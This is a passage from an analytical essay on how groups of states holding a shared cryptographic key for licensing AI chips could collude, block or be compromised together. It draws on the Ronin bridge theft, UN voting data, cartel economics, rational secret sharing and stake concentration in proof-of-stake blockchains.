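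An adversary structure depends on someone correctly judging which groups of holders could be compromised together. Nine holders can form 512 groups (counting the empty one), and each has to be judged. If a group that nobody listed is compromised, the guarantee no longer holds.

### One company and five of nine keys

A shared employer is the most obvious reason for holders to be compromised together, and the 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge shows how easily one can be overlooked. Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, and its bridge moved cryptocurrency on and off that blockchain. The bridge had nine validators, each with its own key, and five signatures could approve a withdrawal, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. Sky Mavis, the company that created the game, ran four of the nine, which on paper left it one signature short of being able to approve a withdrawal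 alone.

Ronin's *Back to Building* recounts that in November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked for help from Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game that had its own validator. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022, thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis obtained all five signatures and took roughly $600 million in cryptocurrency, made up of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, which is pegged to the dollar. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds, according to Fortune (2022). The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

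If each of the nine validators in the example independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the risk of a wrongful signature would be 0.09%. Because one company ran four of them, the thieves needed only that company and any one of the other five, which has a probability of 0.1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), or 4.1%. The forgotten permission, which was no longer used, raised the risk to 10%. The company's control of four validators therefore multiplied the risk by about 46, and the permission multiplied it by a further 2.4. Anyone who asked who ran the validators could have seen the first increase.

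After the theft, Sky Mavis announced that it would require eight of nine signatures, Fortune reported. On the same assumptions, and with Axie DAO's validator independent again, this would cut the risk of wrongful signing from 4.1% to about 0.005%. It would also raise the risk of wrongful blocking from 4.1% to 17%, because any two validators could block, so Sky Mavis could block alone with its four. Ronin went up to 11 validators and aimed for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. The added validators help only to the extent that other organisations run them.

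Like the bridge, a chip key would rely on a fixed number of signatures to protect something valuable. Its holders would probably guard their keys better than a games company did, and a government would be slower to let others sign for it. But a small state without a secure facility might well ask an ally to house its signing equipment, or let the ally sign for it during an emergency, and such permissions tend to last beyond the emergency.

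Holders who work for the same government also share an employer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that several representatives could hold a state's votes on chip rules and be free to vote differently, but they expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. Dividing a state's key shares among its ministries would make the shares harder to steal, but would do little against an order from the head of government.

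### Shared suppliers and shared intelligence

Holders with no shared loyalties can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same equipment, just as many owners of a cryptocurrency may rely on one operator to validate transactions for them. If several holders ran their signing software with the same cloud company, an outage there could stop them all from signing. Chips with short licences would then soon stop working.

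A flaw in signing equipment could be worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver might keep its private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would refuse to sign two conflicting updates. This is a sensible way to prevent double signing, but if every approver used the same kind of device, a single flaw could expose all their keys. Predictable random numbers would be one such flaw. In the earlier signing example, anyone who could predict the first holder's random share of 6 could subtract it from the 56 that the holder sent, divide by 5 and recover the key share.

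This sort of sabotage has been suspected before. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that rival states develop designs together and justify each design choice, which would make a weakness harder to hide. Holders could also buy from different suppliers, though that doesn't help if all the suppliers follow the same flawed standard.

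Honest holders could all make the same mistake if they rely on the same intelligence. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body. Few governments could check such a report themselves. If five holders rely on one ally's assessment that a data centre is training a forbidden model, and the assessment is mistaken or invented, all five may refuse a legitimate licence in good faith.

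### How closely states vote together

Alliances and economic dependence are harder to trace than payrolls, and votes in the UN General Assembly are the nearest thing to a record of their effects. In 2024 the Assembly adopted 342 resolutions, 95 of them by a vote. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* gives each country one point for voting as the United States did, none for voting the opposite way, and half a point if only one of the two abstained or the other country was absent. The average score was 46%, and scores ranged from 21% for Nicaragua to 89% for Israel. France and Germany both scored 72%. A table in the Jewish Virtual Library puts Britain at 77% and Canada at 74%. Both share intelligence with the United States as closely as any countries do, yet Britain voted the opposite way 13 times.

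Raw scores like these are easy to misread. Häge and Hug point out in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* that most such measures ignore agreement that arises by chance, and that they can record agreement only when there is a vote. Both problems are serious here. The United States voted against 54% of the resolutions put to a vote, while the average member voted against 8%. If every country had voted at random in the proportions the State Department gives for the United States and the average member, the average score would have been about 44%, close to the actual 46%. The average therefore provides almost no evidence about loyalty, although scores above 70% probably do provide some. If the 247 resolutions adopted without a vote counted as agreement, the average would rise to about 85%.

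The scores can also move when only one country changes how it votes. In 2025 the United States opposed 90% of the resolutions put to a vote, according to News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), which relays a Japanese report. Allies that voted exactly as before could still appear to have drifted away. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) offers a better measure. It places each state on a scale by its position towards the US-led liberal order, from 1946 to 2012, and uses the content of the resolutions to keep the scale comparable as the agenda changes. One scale may still miss a bloc that forms over a single subject, and *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) uses two.

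Davis and Liu (2026) tested whether ties between states make them vote together or merely reflect shared opinions. Their preliminary draft, *Network Ties, Social Capital, and Multilateral Cooperation*, covers about 200 countries from 1961 to 2014, grouped by their pattern of defence pacts. In the most closely tied group, mainly the United States and its allies in Europe and Latin America, any two members had a 98.5% chance of sharing a pact, after allowing for factors such as distance and trade. In the most isolated group, which often included China and India, the chance was 9.2%. Across 2,643 controversial votes, full membership of the closely tied group made a state about three percentage points more likely to vote with that group's majority. Belonging to many of the same international organisations had a larger effect, and trade agreements had no effect.

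Three points is modest, but it is what the ties seem to add to each country's usual voting habits, not an estimate of how often allies agree. The effect was much the same for votes on nuclear weapons and disarmament as for votes on human rights, which suggests it might extend to AI chips. The trade result is weaker evidence that economic dependence is harmless, because Davis and Liu counted formal trade agreements. The United States, China and Japan came out as isolated because they had relatively few, but a state can depend heavily on one of them for loans or exports without any such agreement.

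Formal coordination doesn't always produce a bloc either. European Union members vote together on most UN resolutions, but they split over nuclear weapons. *Does CFSP co-ordination foster convergence?* (2025) finds that their votes on nuclear weapons hardly converged between 1979 and 2022, despite decades of a common foreign policy. Ragger's master's thesis, *EU cohesion at UN* (2021), finds that members drifted apart on disarmament over the preceding six years because those outside NATO increasingly broke with the majority. Treating the EU as one bloc when counting the holders of a chip key might therefore be a mistake, and treating its NATO members as independent might be a worse one.

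Blocs also change faster than chips wear out. In March 2022, 141 states supported a resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2025, only 79 supported a pro-Ukrainian resolution, according to Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026). The texts differed, and a state that stopped voting yes did not necessarily side with Russia. But on 24 February 2025 the United States voted with Russia, North Korea and Belarus on a resolution about the war, according to JNS's *Israel follows US as it votes with Russia for first time*. A designer who grouped the holders in 2022 and wired their public keys into the silicon would have had the wrong groups within three years.

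General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a state risks little by voting to please an ally. Refusing a chip licence would cost somebody money and might bring retaliation. That could make allies less willing to follow each other on licences than they are in the General Assembly, but a great power would also push them much harder over AI chips than over a symbolic resolution. The votes therefore help in guessing which states belong on the same line of an adversary structure, but are much less useful for estimating the probability of those states being compromised together.

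### Rivals as key holders

Rivals may make better key holders than friends, who can be compromised together, because a bribe or threat that wins over one rival is likely to alarm the other. Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to the hardware. Two blocs that distrust each other could each build a security processor to the same specification. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the chip would lock if the results didn't match. Each processor would block any back door in the other, and countries in neither bloc could also trust the chip if they trusted the two blocs not to collude. Security might rise from perhaps 5% of a chip's cost to 10%, which might be bearable.

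Rivalry protects a key only if a valid signature needs both rivals, which also lets either one block it. The hardware has the same weakness, since either bloc could presumably stop the chips by building a processor that deliberately disagrees. With three rival blocs of three holders each and a quorum of five, no bloc can sign or block alone. This avoids the worst deadlocks, but any two blocs can combine against the third.

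The UN Security Council gives some idea of how much mutual vetoes obstruct decisions. Resolutions need nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape* (Brangwin) reports 57 resolutions adopted and three vetoed in 2020, and 46 adopted and seven vetoed in 2024. In 2025, the Council had adopted only 24 by late September. These figures understate the deadlock, because governments abandon some drafts before a vote when they expect a veto.

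In 2024, vetoes stopped 13% of the Council drafts that reached a vote. If rival approvers vetoed quarterly extensions of the chip rules at that rate, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be 43%. That is only a rough illustration, since the Council votes on many subjects and routine renewals might be less contentious. It also assumes that the four votes are independent, but a serious quarrel could easily last all year. The two kinds of veto also have different effects, since a vetoed resolution leaves things as they were, while a vetoed extension would let the rules lapse.

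## How a bloc of holders forms and what it can gain

Holders who trust one another still need a reason to misuse a chip key together. They can have one even if no outsider bribes or threatens them, because a large enough bloc can use its signatures to take something from the other holders and divide it among its members.

### What a bloc can take

A bloc with enough members to sign licences could exempt its own chips from the rules, for instance by licensing a data centre that it has not declared. If each licence covers a single device, the bloc could also restrict a rival by refusing to sign for the rival's chips while signing for its own. Or it could write a general rule that puts one country's hardware at a disadvantage. For example, a seemingly neutral limit on the number of chips in a cluster would restrict a state with many weak chips more than a state with fewer powerful ones.

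A bloc that can only block renewals has to bargain, withholding them until the others give it technology, access to computing power or a change of policy. Aarne and Petrie list several ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead in AI, including a system in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power. They don't expect blocs to use that veto regularly, but they think it would let states that have fallen behind press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A leading state would probably regard such pressure as extortion.

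The threat works best if the bloc can keep its own chips running. With a quorum of five out of seven, three holders can refuse to license everyone else's chips, but the other four can refuse in return. Neither side can reach five signatures, so all the chips stop, and the side that can go without them longer wins. With a quorum of four, a bloc of four can license its own chips and refuse all others, while the remaining three can neither license their own chips nor block the bloc's. A quorum above a simple majority therefore lets a smaller bloc make the threat, but makes it harder for the bloc to gain from it.

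### Three holders and one prize

In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two holders can sign together, or block a signature by refusing to sign. Suppose that states A, B and C share such a key, and that the two who sign can divide 100 units of scarce computing time as they like. Economists call this a divide-the-dollar game. A and B might take 50 each. C, who has nothing, then offers B 60 and keeps 40. A, now left out, offers C 50, and the bidding goes on. An equal three-way split doesn't end it, because any two holders could exclude the third and get 50 each instead of 33.

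No other division would stop such offers either. Each pair of holders would have to receive all 100 units between them, because a pair with less could do better by splitting the 100 units between themselves. The amounts for the three pairs would then add up to 300 units. That sum counts each holder twice, so the division would require 150 units, and there are only 100.

Any bloc can break up, but another replaces it, so some holder is always left out. B might also turn down C's offer of 60, because C could later desert B, and 50 from a reliable partner may be worth more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a book in 1944, singled out the three possible 50–50 splits for roughly this reason.

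In the basic flexHEG configuration, two of the three holders could only approve extensions of the current rules. If a majority vote decided everything, holders could form a majority bloc to control every rule.

### How large a bloc grows

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that a coalition grows until it is just large enough to win, because an extra member would take a share of the gains without adding anything. With nine holders and a quorum of five, a prize of 100 split equally gives each member 20 in a bloc of five, but about 14 in a bloc of seven. Riker assumed that the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, can divide it freely, and know how much support they have.

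Governments in parliamentary democracies often include a party they don't need, or govern without a majority. A bloc of key holders might also want a spare member. If it has only the five members it needs, any one of them can ruin the plan by falling ill, losing an election or demanding a larger share. With a sixth, the bloc can proceed without any one member. Sharing some gains also takes little from the existing members. The bloc can give another ally the same exemption at no expense, although the military lead it provides shrinks with every state that has it.

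### What keeps a pact together

Allies often have other dealings they don't want to spoil, which makes their promises to each other easier to believe. Holders without an alliance can still keep a pact if they expect to deal with each other again and to lose more from the pact's collapse than they would gain by cheating. In a blocking pact, for example, a member could cheat by secretly signing for the state the bloc is pressuring, in return for a private favour.

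Let c be a member's yearly payoff from keeping the pact, d its payoff in the year it breaks the pact, and p its yearly payoff after the pact has collapsed, with d larger than c and c larger than p. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the pact for ever is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

Breaking it is worth d now and p in every later year, or d + δp / (1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

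δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

If c is 3, d is 5 and p is 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so the pact holds if each member cares at least half as much about next year as about this year. That is not very demanding, but δ must also account for the chance that the member won't be there to receive next year's payoff. If a government cares only about its own time in office, discounts the future by only 5% a year and has an even chance of losing office by next year, its δ is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, and it would break the pact.

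A penalty for leaving makes the condition easier to meet. If an ally would cancel aid worth 1 after a betrayal, breaking the pact yields only 4 and the required δ falls to 1/3. If the aid is worth 2, a government gains nothing by cheating, and even one with no interest in the future would keep the pact.

Short licences also help the bloc. Suppose the same payoffs apply to each quarter, and partners notice and punish a betrayal within three months instead of a year. A member then needs to give the next quarter a weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to a weight of only 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.06, on the next year. Shortening licences to limit the damage from a stolen key therefore makes it easier for colluding holders to discipline one another.

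Larger blocs are harder to hold together. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the textbook case of n firms that share a monopoly's profit equally, where a firm that cheats can take the whole profit for one period, after which the profit disappears. The cartel holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three members and 0.8 for five. A key holder who cheated could seldom take the whole gain, so these figures are probably too high for a pact among key holders, but the temptation to cheat should still grow as each member's share shrinks.

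Members must also be able to tell who cheated. Suppose five of seven holders must sign a licence, and three agree to block it. If it is issued anyway, at least one of the three must have signed, but an ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which. Colluding firms that see only falling sales have a similar problem, because they cannot tell a partner's secret discount from weak demand. In one well-known theory that Levenstein and Suslow describe, such firms start price wars even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. A multisignature identifies the signers, which helps outsiders hold key holders to account but would also help a bloc police its members.

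### How long cartels last

Price-fixing cartels are the best-documented pacts of this kind. Levenstein and Suslow surveyed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* found a similar pattern among the 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished up to 2022. They lasted four years on average, about 20% broke up in under three months, and the longest survived for around twenty years. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* gives a traditional rule of thumb of five to eight years, but suggests that better detection may have shortened cartels' lives.

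Five years is also the working life that Petrie assumed for a chip, so a pact as durable as the average cartel could last as long as the hardware. If cartels broke up at a constant rate, a five-year average would give a pact about an 80% chance of surviving any given year, well above the 0.5 in the example. But many cartels break up early, so a new pact is less likely than that to survive the year, and one that has lasted a few years is probably more likely to. These figures come mainly from discovered cartels, and undiscovered ones may have been quite different.

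Cheating, the danger that the formula describes, only occasionally breaks up cartels. Levenstein and Suslow found that the most common causes of breakup were new competitors and disagreements over how to adjust the bargain when conditions changed. Key holders could easily have similar disagreements, since AI changes fast and three holders can always find a different way to divide a prize. The comparison is weaker for new competitors, because high prices attract other firms into a market, but nobody can become a key holder without approval under the scheme. The nearest equivalent is a state that starts to make AI chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie expect that states able to produce their own chips could leave an agreement in this way, though only gradually.

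*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. A third of them compensated members whose sales fell short of the agreed share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, which suggests that punishment is often a sign of a pact already in trouble. Firms close to bankruptcy were too impatient to collude for long. By analogy, a stable pact among chip key holders would probably include a plan to compensate members who lose by it, and the member least likely to stay in it might be a government that expects to lose power.

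The risk of breakup also rose significantly after 1995, when competition authorities began to pursue international cartels more vigorously. Colluding governments have no prosecutor above them, which is one reason to think that a pact among states could outlast one among firms. OPEC, a group of oil-exporting states that limits its members' output, has survived since 1960 even though its members have often exceeded their quotas.

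### How self-interested holders exchange their shares

The members of a bloc that has agreed to sign may not trust one another enough to produce the signature. Cryptographers study a closely related problem called rational secret sharing. The usual theory divides holders into honest ones, who follow the instructions, and corrupt ones, who may do anything. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assumed instead that every holder is self-interested. Each wants first to learn the secret, and second for as few others as possible to learn it.

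Suppose three shares can rebuild a secret and all the holders are meant to send theirs at the same moment. If exactly two others send their shares, a holder who stays silent can combine them with its own to learn the secret, while the two senders cannot. In every other case, silence leaves it no worse off than sending, so holders who reason this way all stay silent. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem with heirs who each hold part of the directions to a hidden pot of gold. Each hopes to learn the location from the others without giving anything away.

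Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which is the last. Nobody has a reason to send a share in the last round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague proved that no procedure with a known time limit works under their assumptions. A pact can fail in the same way if its members know exactly when it will end.

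The solution is to make the end unpredictable. In a simplified version for three holders, each tosses a coin and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. They then reveal the coins. If anyone with heads withheld its share, the others stop for good. Otherwise they start again with fresh shares, until all three coins land heads together. A holder who cheats has a one-in-four chance that both others sent their shares, which lets it learn the secret alone. Otherwise nobody ever learns it. If learning the secret together is worth 1 and learning it alone is worth 3, cheating is worth 0.75, so the holder sends its share. If learning it alone is worth 5, cheating is worth 1.25, so the coins must land heads less often to deter it. With heads one time in three, the value of cheating falls to 5/9. Lowering the chance of heads also makes the protocol slower. The full version takes 5/α³ steps on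 average, where α is the chance of heads, or 135 steps at one in three.

Halpern and Teague assume that each holder wants the result and prefers that others not get it. This fits a secret bloc much better than ordinary licensing, where an honest holder wants a legitimate chip to receive its licence and doesn't mind who else sees it. If A and B agree to sign a private extension of old rules and A sends its contribution first, B can complete the signature and keep it from A. Halpern and Teague found that no procedure satisfies their conditions when there are only two holders and both shares are needed, even with unlimited time. Two allied governments could probably cooperate anyway, since a cheated ally can retaliate elsewhere, but two rivals might find this a real obstacle.

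### Paying a holder to break the pact

A scheme's designers can try to make betrayal more attractive than collusion. The economist Jean Tirole set out the basic idea in 1986, using the example of an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker may pay the supervisor to hide bad news, but the owner can prevent this by promising the supervisor more for reporting it than the worker would pay for silence. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later extended the theory to colluders who hide information from one another. Each colluder may misstate how much they value the pact, which makes a side deal harder to reach, and the designer can exploit that difficulty.

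The reward may have to be large. In a three-member pact with the earlier payoffs and a δ of 0.8, keeping the pact is worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 to each member. A member that reports it receives the reward now and 1 a year starting next year. Those later payoffs are worth 4, so the reward must exceed 11. But the other two members can bid for its silence. If a report would leave each of them with 1 a year starting now, which is worth 5, each would pay up to 10 to prevent it, and the reward would have to exceed 31. It must also cover whatever the informer forfeits by leaving, as *Proof of Diligence* (2024) points out in a design for checking blockchain transactions.

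*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) applies this approach to shared keys. Every holder leaves a deposit with an escrow service. Anyone who proves that a bloc has misused the key collects part of the deposits, and everyone else loses theirs. Suppose there are nine holders, a quorum of five, and deposits of 10 each. If a misuse brings the bloc 100, each of its five members gets 20. The first to report receives 40 and gives up its own deposit, a net gain of 30. A member who expects someone else to report also does better by trying to report first. Every member should therefore report, and because they can all foresee this, the bloc should never form.

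The bloc can respond with deposits of its own. If each member forfeits 15 to a side fund whenever anyone reports, reporting brings only 15 and collusion pays again. Yakira and colleagues give a stricter condition to guard against this. In this example, it requires the whole prize to be worth less than one and a half deposits, so each holder would have to deposit about 67 to protect a prize of 100. Even that fails if some members can stake two and a half deposits or more, which a rich state could. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) offers informers all the money in the escrow and lets them collect it through a new account that no side contract covers. The new account hides who informed, so the bloc can't fine the informer alone, but it can still fine every member.

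The size of the deposits also depends on how long the bloc gains from a misuse. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models a committee that sells access to an outsider, but the arithmetic is the same for a bloc that keeps the gain for itself. If a wrongful exemption is worth 1 each quarter and lasts for a chip's five-year life, the penalty must be at least 20, ignoring any discount for time. If the exemption expires after a quarter and the bloc loses its seats once caught, a penalty of 1 is enough. If the chance of detection is only one in four, the penalty must be four times as large. Short validity periods therefore protect strongly against a single act of collusion, though they make a continuing pact easier to enforce.

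States are harder to deter than the investors in these models. Somebody would have to hold their deposits and be willing to confiscate them from a great power, and somebody would have to judge the accusation. Yakira and colleagues' escrow can verify by calculation that an informer has the secret key, but no calculation can show whether a properly signed chip rule was a safety measure or an attack on a rival. Money also may not compensate a government for losing an ally or forgoing a military advantage, and the scheme cannot control the penalties for leaving an alliance.

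Individuals may be easier to reward for exposing collusion than governments. The international cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, broke up in 1995 after Mark Whitacre, an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, cooperated with the FBI. But an official who exposed a secret pact between governments could be prosecuted at home for revealing state secrets, and a key-holding body could do little to protect them.

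### Whether states would take the risk

One might doubt that governments would gamble with a system meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie's stability model offers some support for that doubt. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1, and gives losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. A state that breaks the agreement first gains only if

U × (1 − q) × w > 1

where U is the value of winning the race, q is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and w is the breaker's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the breaker needs a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would make such good odds very unlikely. They admit that the result is sensitive to U, however, and if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough.

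In this model, defection means that one side secretly breaks the rules and the other responds by abandoning them. A pact to misuse the key is different because a bloc that outvotes a rival breaks no rule, and the rival's chips remain bound by the new rule. The bloc can also start small, with a technical limit or a delayed renewal that nobody would call the start of a race. But its members would have to share the gains, and a leading AI state could retaliate through trade or military pressure.

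Aarne and Petrie consider the danger of such votes against a leading AI state serious enough that they expect major states to insist on vetoes. If major states get them, the easiest targets for a hostile rule would be states that depend heavily on AI chips but can neither block the rule nor make their own chips.

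## What proof-of-stake networks show about concentration and cartels

Proof-of-stake blockchains resemble a shared chip key more closely than price-fixing cartels do, because the firms in those cartels never had to sign anything together. Participants called validators run these networks, with no single company or government in charge. Validators lock up money, sign votes on which transactions count, and can lose the money if they cheat. Ethereum, the largest of these networks, has worked this way since September 2022, and a group that controlled enough of its votes could gain a great deal.

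### What a share of the votes can do

Running a validator on Ethereum requires a deposit of at least 32 ether, the network's currency. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random to propose a block, which is a batch of transactions. Other validators then sign votes for the block they think comes next. Each vote counts in proportion to the deposit, or stake, behind it. Once validators with two thirds of the stake support a block, it becomes final, and software that follows the protocol will not reverse it.

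If a validator signs two conflicting votes, the signatures prove that it broke the rules. The protocol then expels it and destroys some or all of its stake, which is called slashing. The penalty grows with the number of validators caught at about the same time, so a lone operator with a badly configured backup loses little, while a large group that attacks together can lose its entire stake.

*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, sets out what attackers could do with different shares of the stake.

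| Share of stake | What its holders can do | Nearest equivalent for a chip key |
|---|---|---|
| Just over one third | Stop blocks from becoming final by not voting, or (with luck and good timing) make two conflicting histories final | Blocking coalition, or double signing |
| Just over one half | Decide which blocks the others build on, and so keep chosen transactions out | None |
| Two thirds | Make any valid history final, and replace one that was already final | Signing coalition |

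Conflicting histories are possible because attackers with 34% of the stake can vote for both. If half of the honest validators see one version first and half see the other, each version gets 34% plus 33%, just over two thirds. Each honest validator has signed only once, like the honest holders in the earlier double-signing example.

Ethereum also has a remedy for blocking that no published chip design includes. If validators with 40% of the stake stop voting, the other 60% cannot reach the required two thirds. The protocol then gradually drains the absentees' deposits until the active validators hold two thirds of the remaining stake. If the total stake was 100 units, this happens when the absentees' 40 units have shrunk to 30, so blocking costs them a quarter of their money. If validators with half of the stake stop voting, they lose half of their money.

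A chip key scheme could copy this by reducing the weight of any holder who repeatedly refused to sign. A blocking coalition could then delay licences but not stop them permanently. The danger is that the rule would treat a holder whom somebody had cut off as if they had refused. If a proof-of-stake network split evenly in two, each half would treat the other as absent and reduce its stake, and each would eventually finalise its own version of the history. Key holders who fell out badly enough could likewise end up as two rival authorities, each with a valid quorum.

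### Who holds the stake

Ethereum has more than 920,000 active validators, but an old limit of 32 ether per validator inflated that number, according to *When Staking Rewards Compound* (2026). One company could run thousands of them. In July 2026 Lido, the largest staking service, began merging its validators into bigger ones, which would cut the network's total by about a third, The Block reported in *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH* (2026). The merger doesn't change who controls the stake. The number of keys is therefore a poor measure of the number of holders, and *Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* (2026) recommends counting independent stakers instead.

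Two sets of figures do this, at least roughly. *Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) lists the 50 largest stakers in February, and *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, August 2026) lists the top ten.

| Staker | Type | February | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | Liquid staking | 23.4% | 22.3% |
| Binance | Exchange | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| ether.fi | Liquid staking | 6.4% | 5.2% |
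| Coinbase | Exchange | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Figment | Staking company | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Kraken | Exchange | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Blockdaemon | Staking company | 2.7% | 2.7% |

People who follow these networks often summarise such tables with the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of participants who could together disrupt the network. With a threshold of one third of the stake, Ethereum's coefficient was three in both months.

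That number doesn't show that Lido and Binance had fewer possible partners for a blocking coalition by August. In February, the two were less than one percentage point short of a third, so any one of the next 15 stakers could have made up the difference. By August they were almost three points short, and only four others were big enough. The coefficient also doesn't show how much depends on Lido. In August the next nine stakers together held 33.0%, so a blocking coalition without Lido would need at least ten members. The designer of a chip key would want to know every group that could block, as an adversary structure requires, and not only the size of the smallest.

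The coefficient also depends on who counts as a participant. Lido spreads its customers' ether among many operators, who run the validators and might refuse to join an attack. Coinbase has a small share in the table, but its *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* (2026) says that its validators held 12.16% of the stake that quarter. Figment (2026) reports a share of 6.26%, also well above its figure in the table. Both companies may run validators for clients whose stake the tables list under other names, though neither says so.

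Ownership is a third way to measure concentration. Bitmine, a listed company that appears in neither table, had 5.2 million ether staked in November, according to The Block's *Bitmine adds 7,819 ETH as Tom Lee makes the 'hard money' case* (2026). That is about 13% of all staked ether if the staked share of supply is still a third, as Figment reported for the second quarter.

Solana, another large network, looks far less concentrated. Its ten biggest validators hold 22.5% of the stake in Jiang and colleagues' table, and since no other validator can hold more than the tenth, blocking would take at least 18 validators. But the table relies on a 2025 source and lists individual validators, not the companies that run them. "Figment" and "Ledger by Figment" are separate entries, and Coinbase presumably runs other validators besides the one listed as "Coinbase 02".

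### Why stake gathers in a few hands

This concentration did not require a conspiracy. The 32 ether needed to run a validator cost about $55,000 in November 2026, more than most holders own, and someone has to keep the validator online. Much of that work is the same whatever the size of the deposit, so large operators have lower costs per ether.

Liquid staking adds a second advantage. A customer deposits ether with a service such as Lido and receives a token that is a claim on the deposit and its earnings. The customer can sell the token or borrow against it while the ether stays locked up. The more people use a token, the easier it is to sell and the more lenders accept it, which attracts still more users. Customers who already keep their ether on an exchange can earn interest through the exchange without choosing a validator, and the exchange or its partners cast the votes.

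Concentration can also fall. When Lido held 32% in June 2022, Fortune reported criticism that it might be gaining too much control of the network. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 20.7%, although the ether staked through it had more than doubled, according to the research firm Four Pillars. The market had grown much faster than Lido, mainly because institutions arrived. Some of these newcomers are very large, and Four Pillars names Bitmine among those that run their own validators. Will Shannon, who manages relations with operators at Lido, said in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that the dominance of Coinbase, Kraken and Binance was "a lot scarier" than Lido's. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but an exchange can give all its validators the same order more easily than Lido can.

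Coinbase has promised never to exceed 30% of the network. The protocol doesn't enforce this limit and couldn't easily do so, because one company can use any number of addresses. A chip-key scheme with named holders could enforce such a cap more easily, provided it also accounted for who operated each holder's equipment.

### Steem and the votes of depositors

Steem, a blockchain for social media, gave its voting power to 20 elected block producers and a further seat that rotated among the runners-up. According to *SteemOps* (2021), anyone who locked up Steem tokens could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carried the full weight of the voter's tokens. A bloc with 30% of the tokens could therefore back 20 candidates with 30% each. To win even one of those 20 seats from the bloc, holders of more than three sevenths of the remaining tokens would have had to vote for the same candidate.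 Under proportional representation, the bloc would have won six seats.

*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that Steem's top witness seats rarely changed hands and suggested that a few large shareholders controlled them. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival network called Tron, acquired 30% of all Steem tokens, according to the survey *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024). The witnesses froze his tokens so that he could not use them to vote.

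On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up their customers' Steem tokens and used them to vote for Sun's candidates, who took all 20 elected seats. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after customers protested, but Steem released the locked tokens only in 13 weekly instalments. Sun eventually won control. On 20 March his opponents copied the blockchain without his holdings and carried on under the name Hive.

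The exchanges could decide the election with their customers' tokens without needing permission, even though the customers had not taken a side by buying them. A custodian could do the same with a chip key if several states left their signing equipment with one contractor, or let one international body hold their shares in trust. Steem's witnesses also weakened their own position by freezing the tokens of someone who had broken no rule, the kind of vote Aarne and Petrie expect major states to fear.

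### Trading votes on EOS

EOS, which launched in June 2018, had a similar system with 21 elected block producers, who earned newly created tokens. That September, someone leaked a spreadsheet that appeared to come from Huobi, one of the producers. It seemed to show Huobi voting for other producers in return for their votes and, in some cases, a share of their income. Huobi denied any such financial agreements, and the allegations remained unproven.

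The votes were public, so researchers could look for signs of a deal. *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (2022) searched for accounts that voted for each other within seven days and for groups with unusually dense ties. One peak in mutual voting came from four accounts. Three of them each exchanged votes with the fourth through a separate go-between account. This pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, since two competent producers might sincerely support each other.

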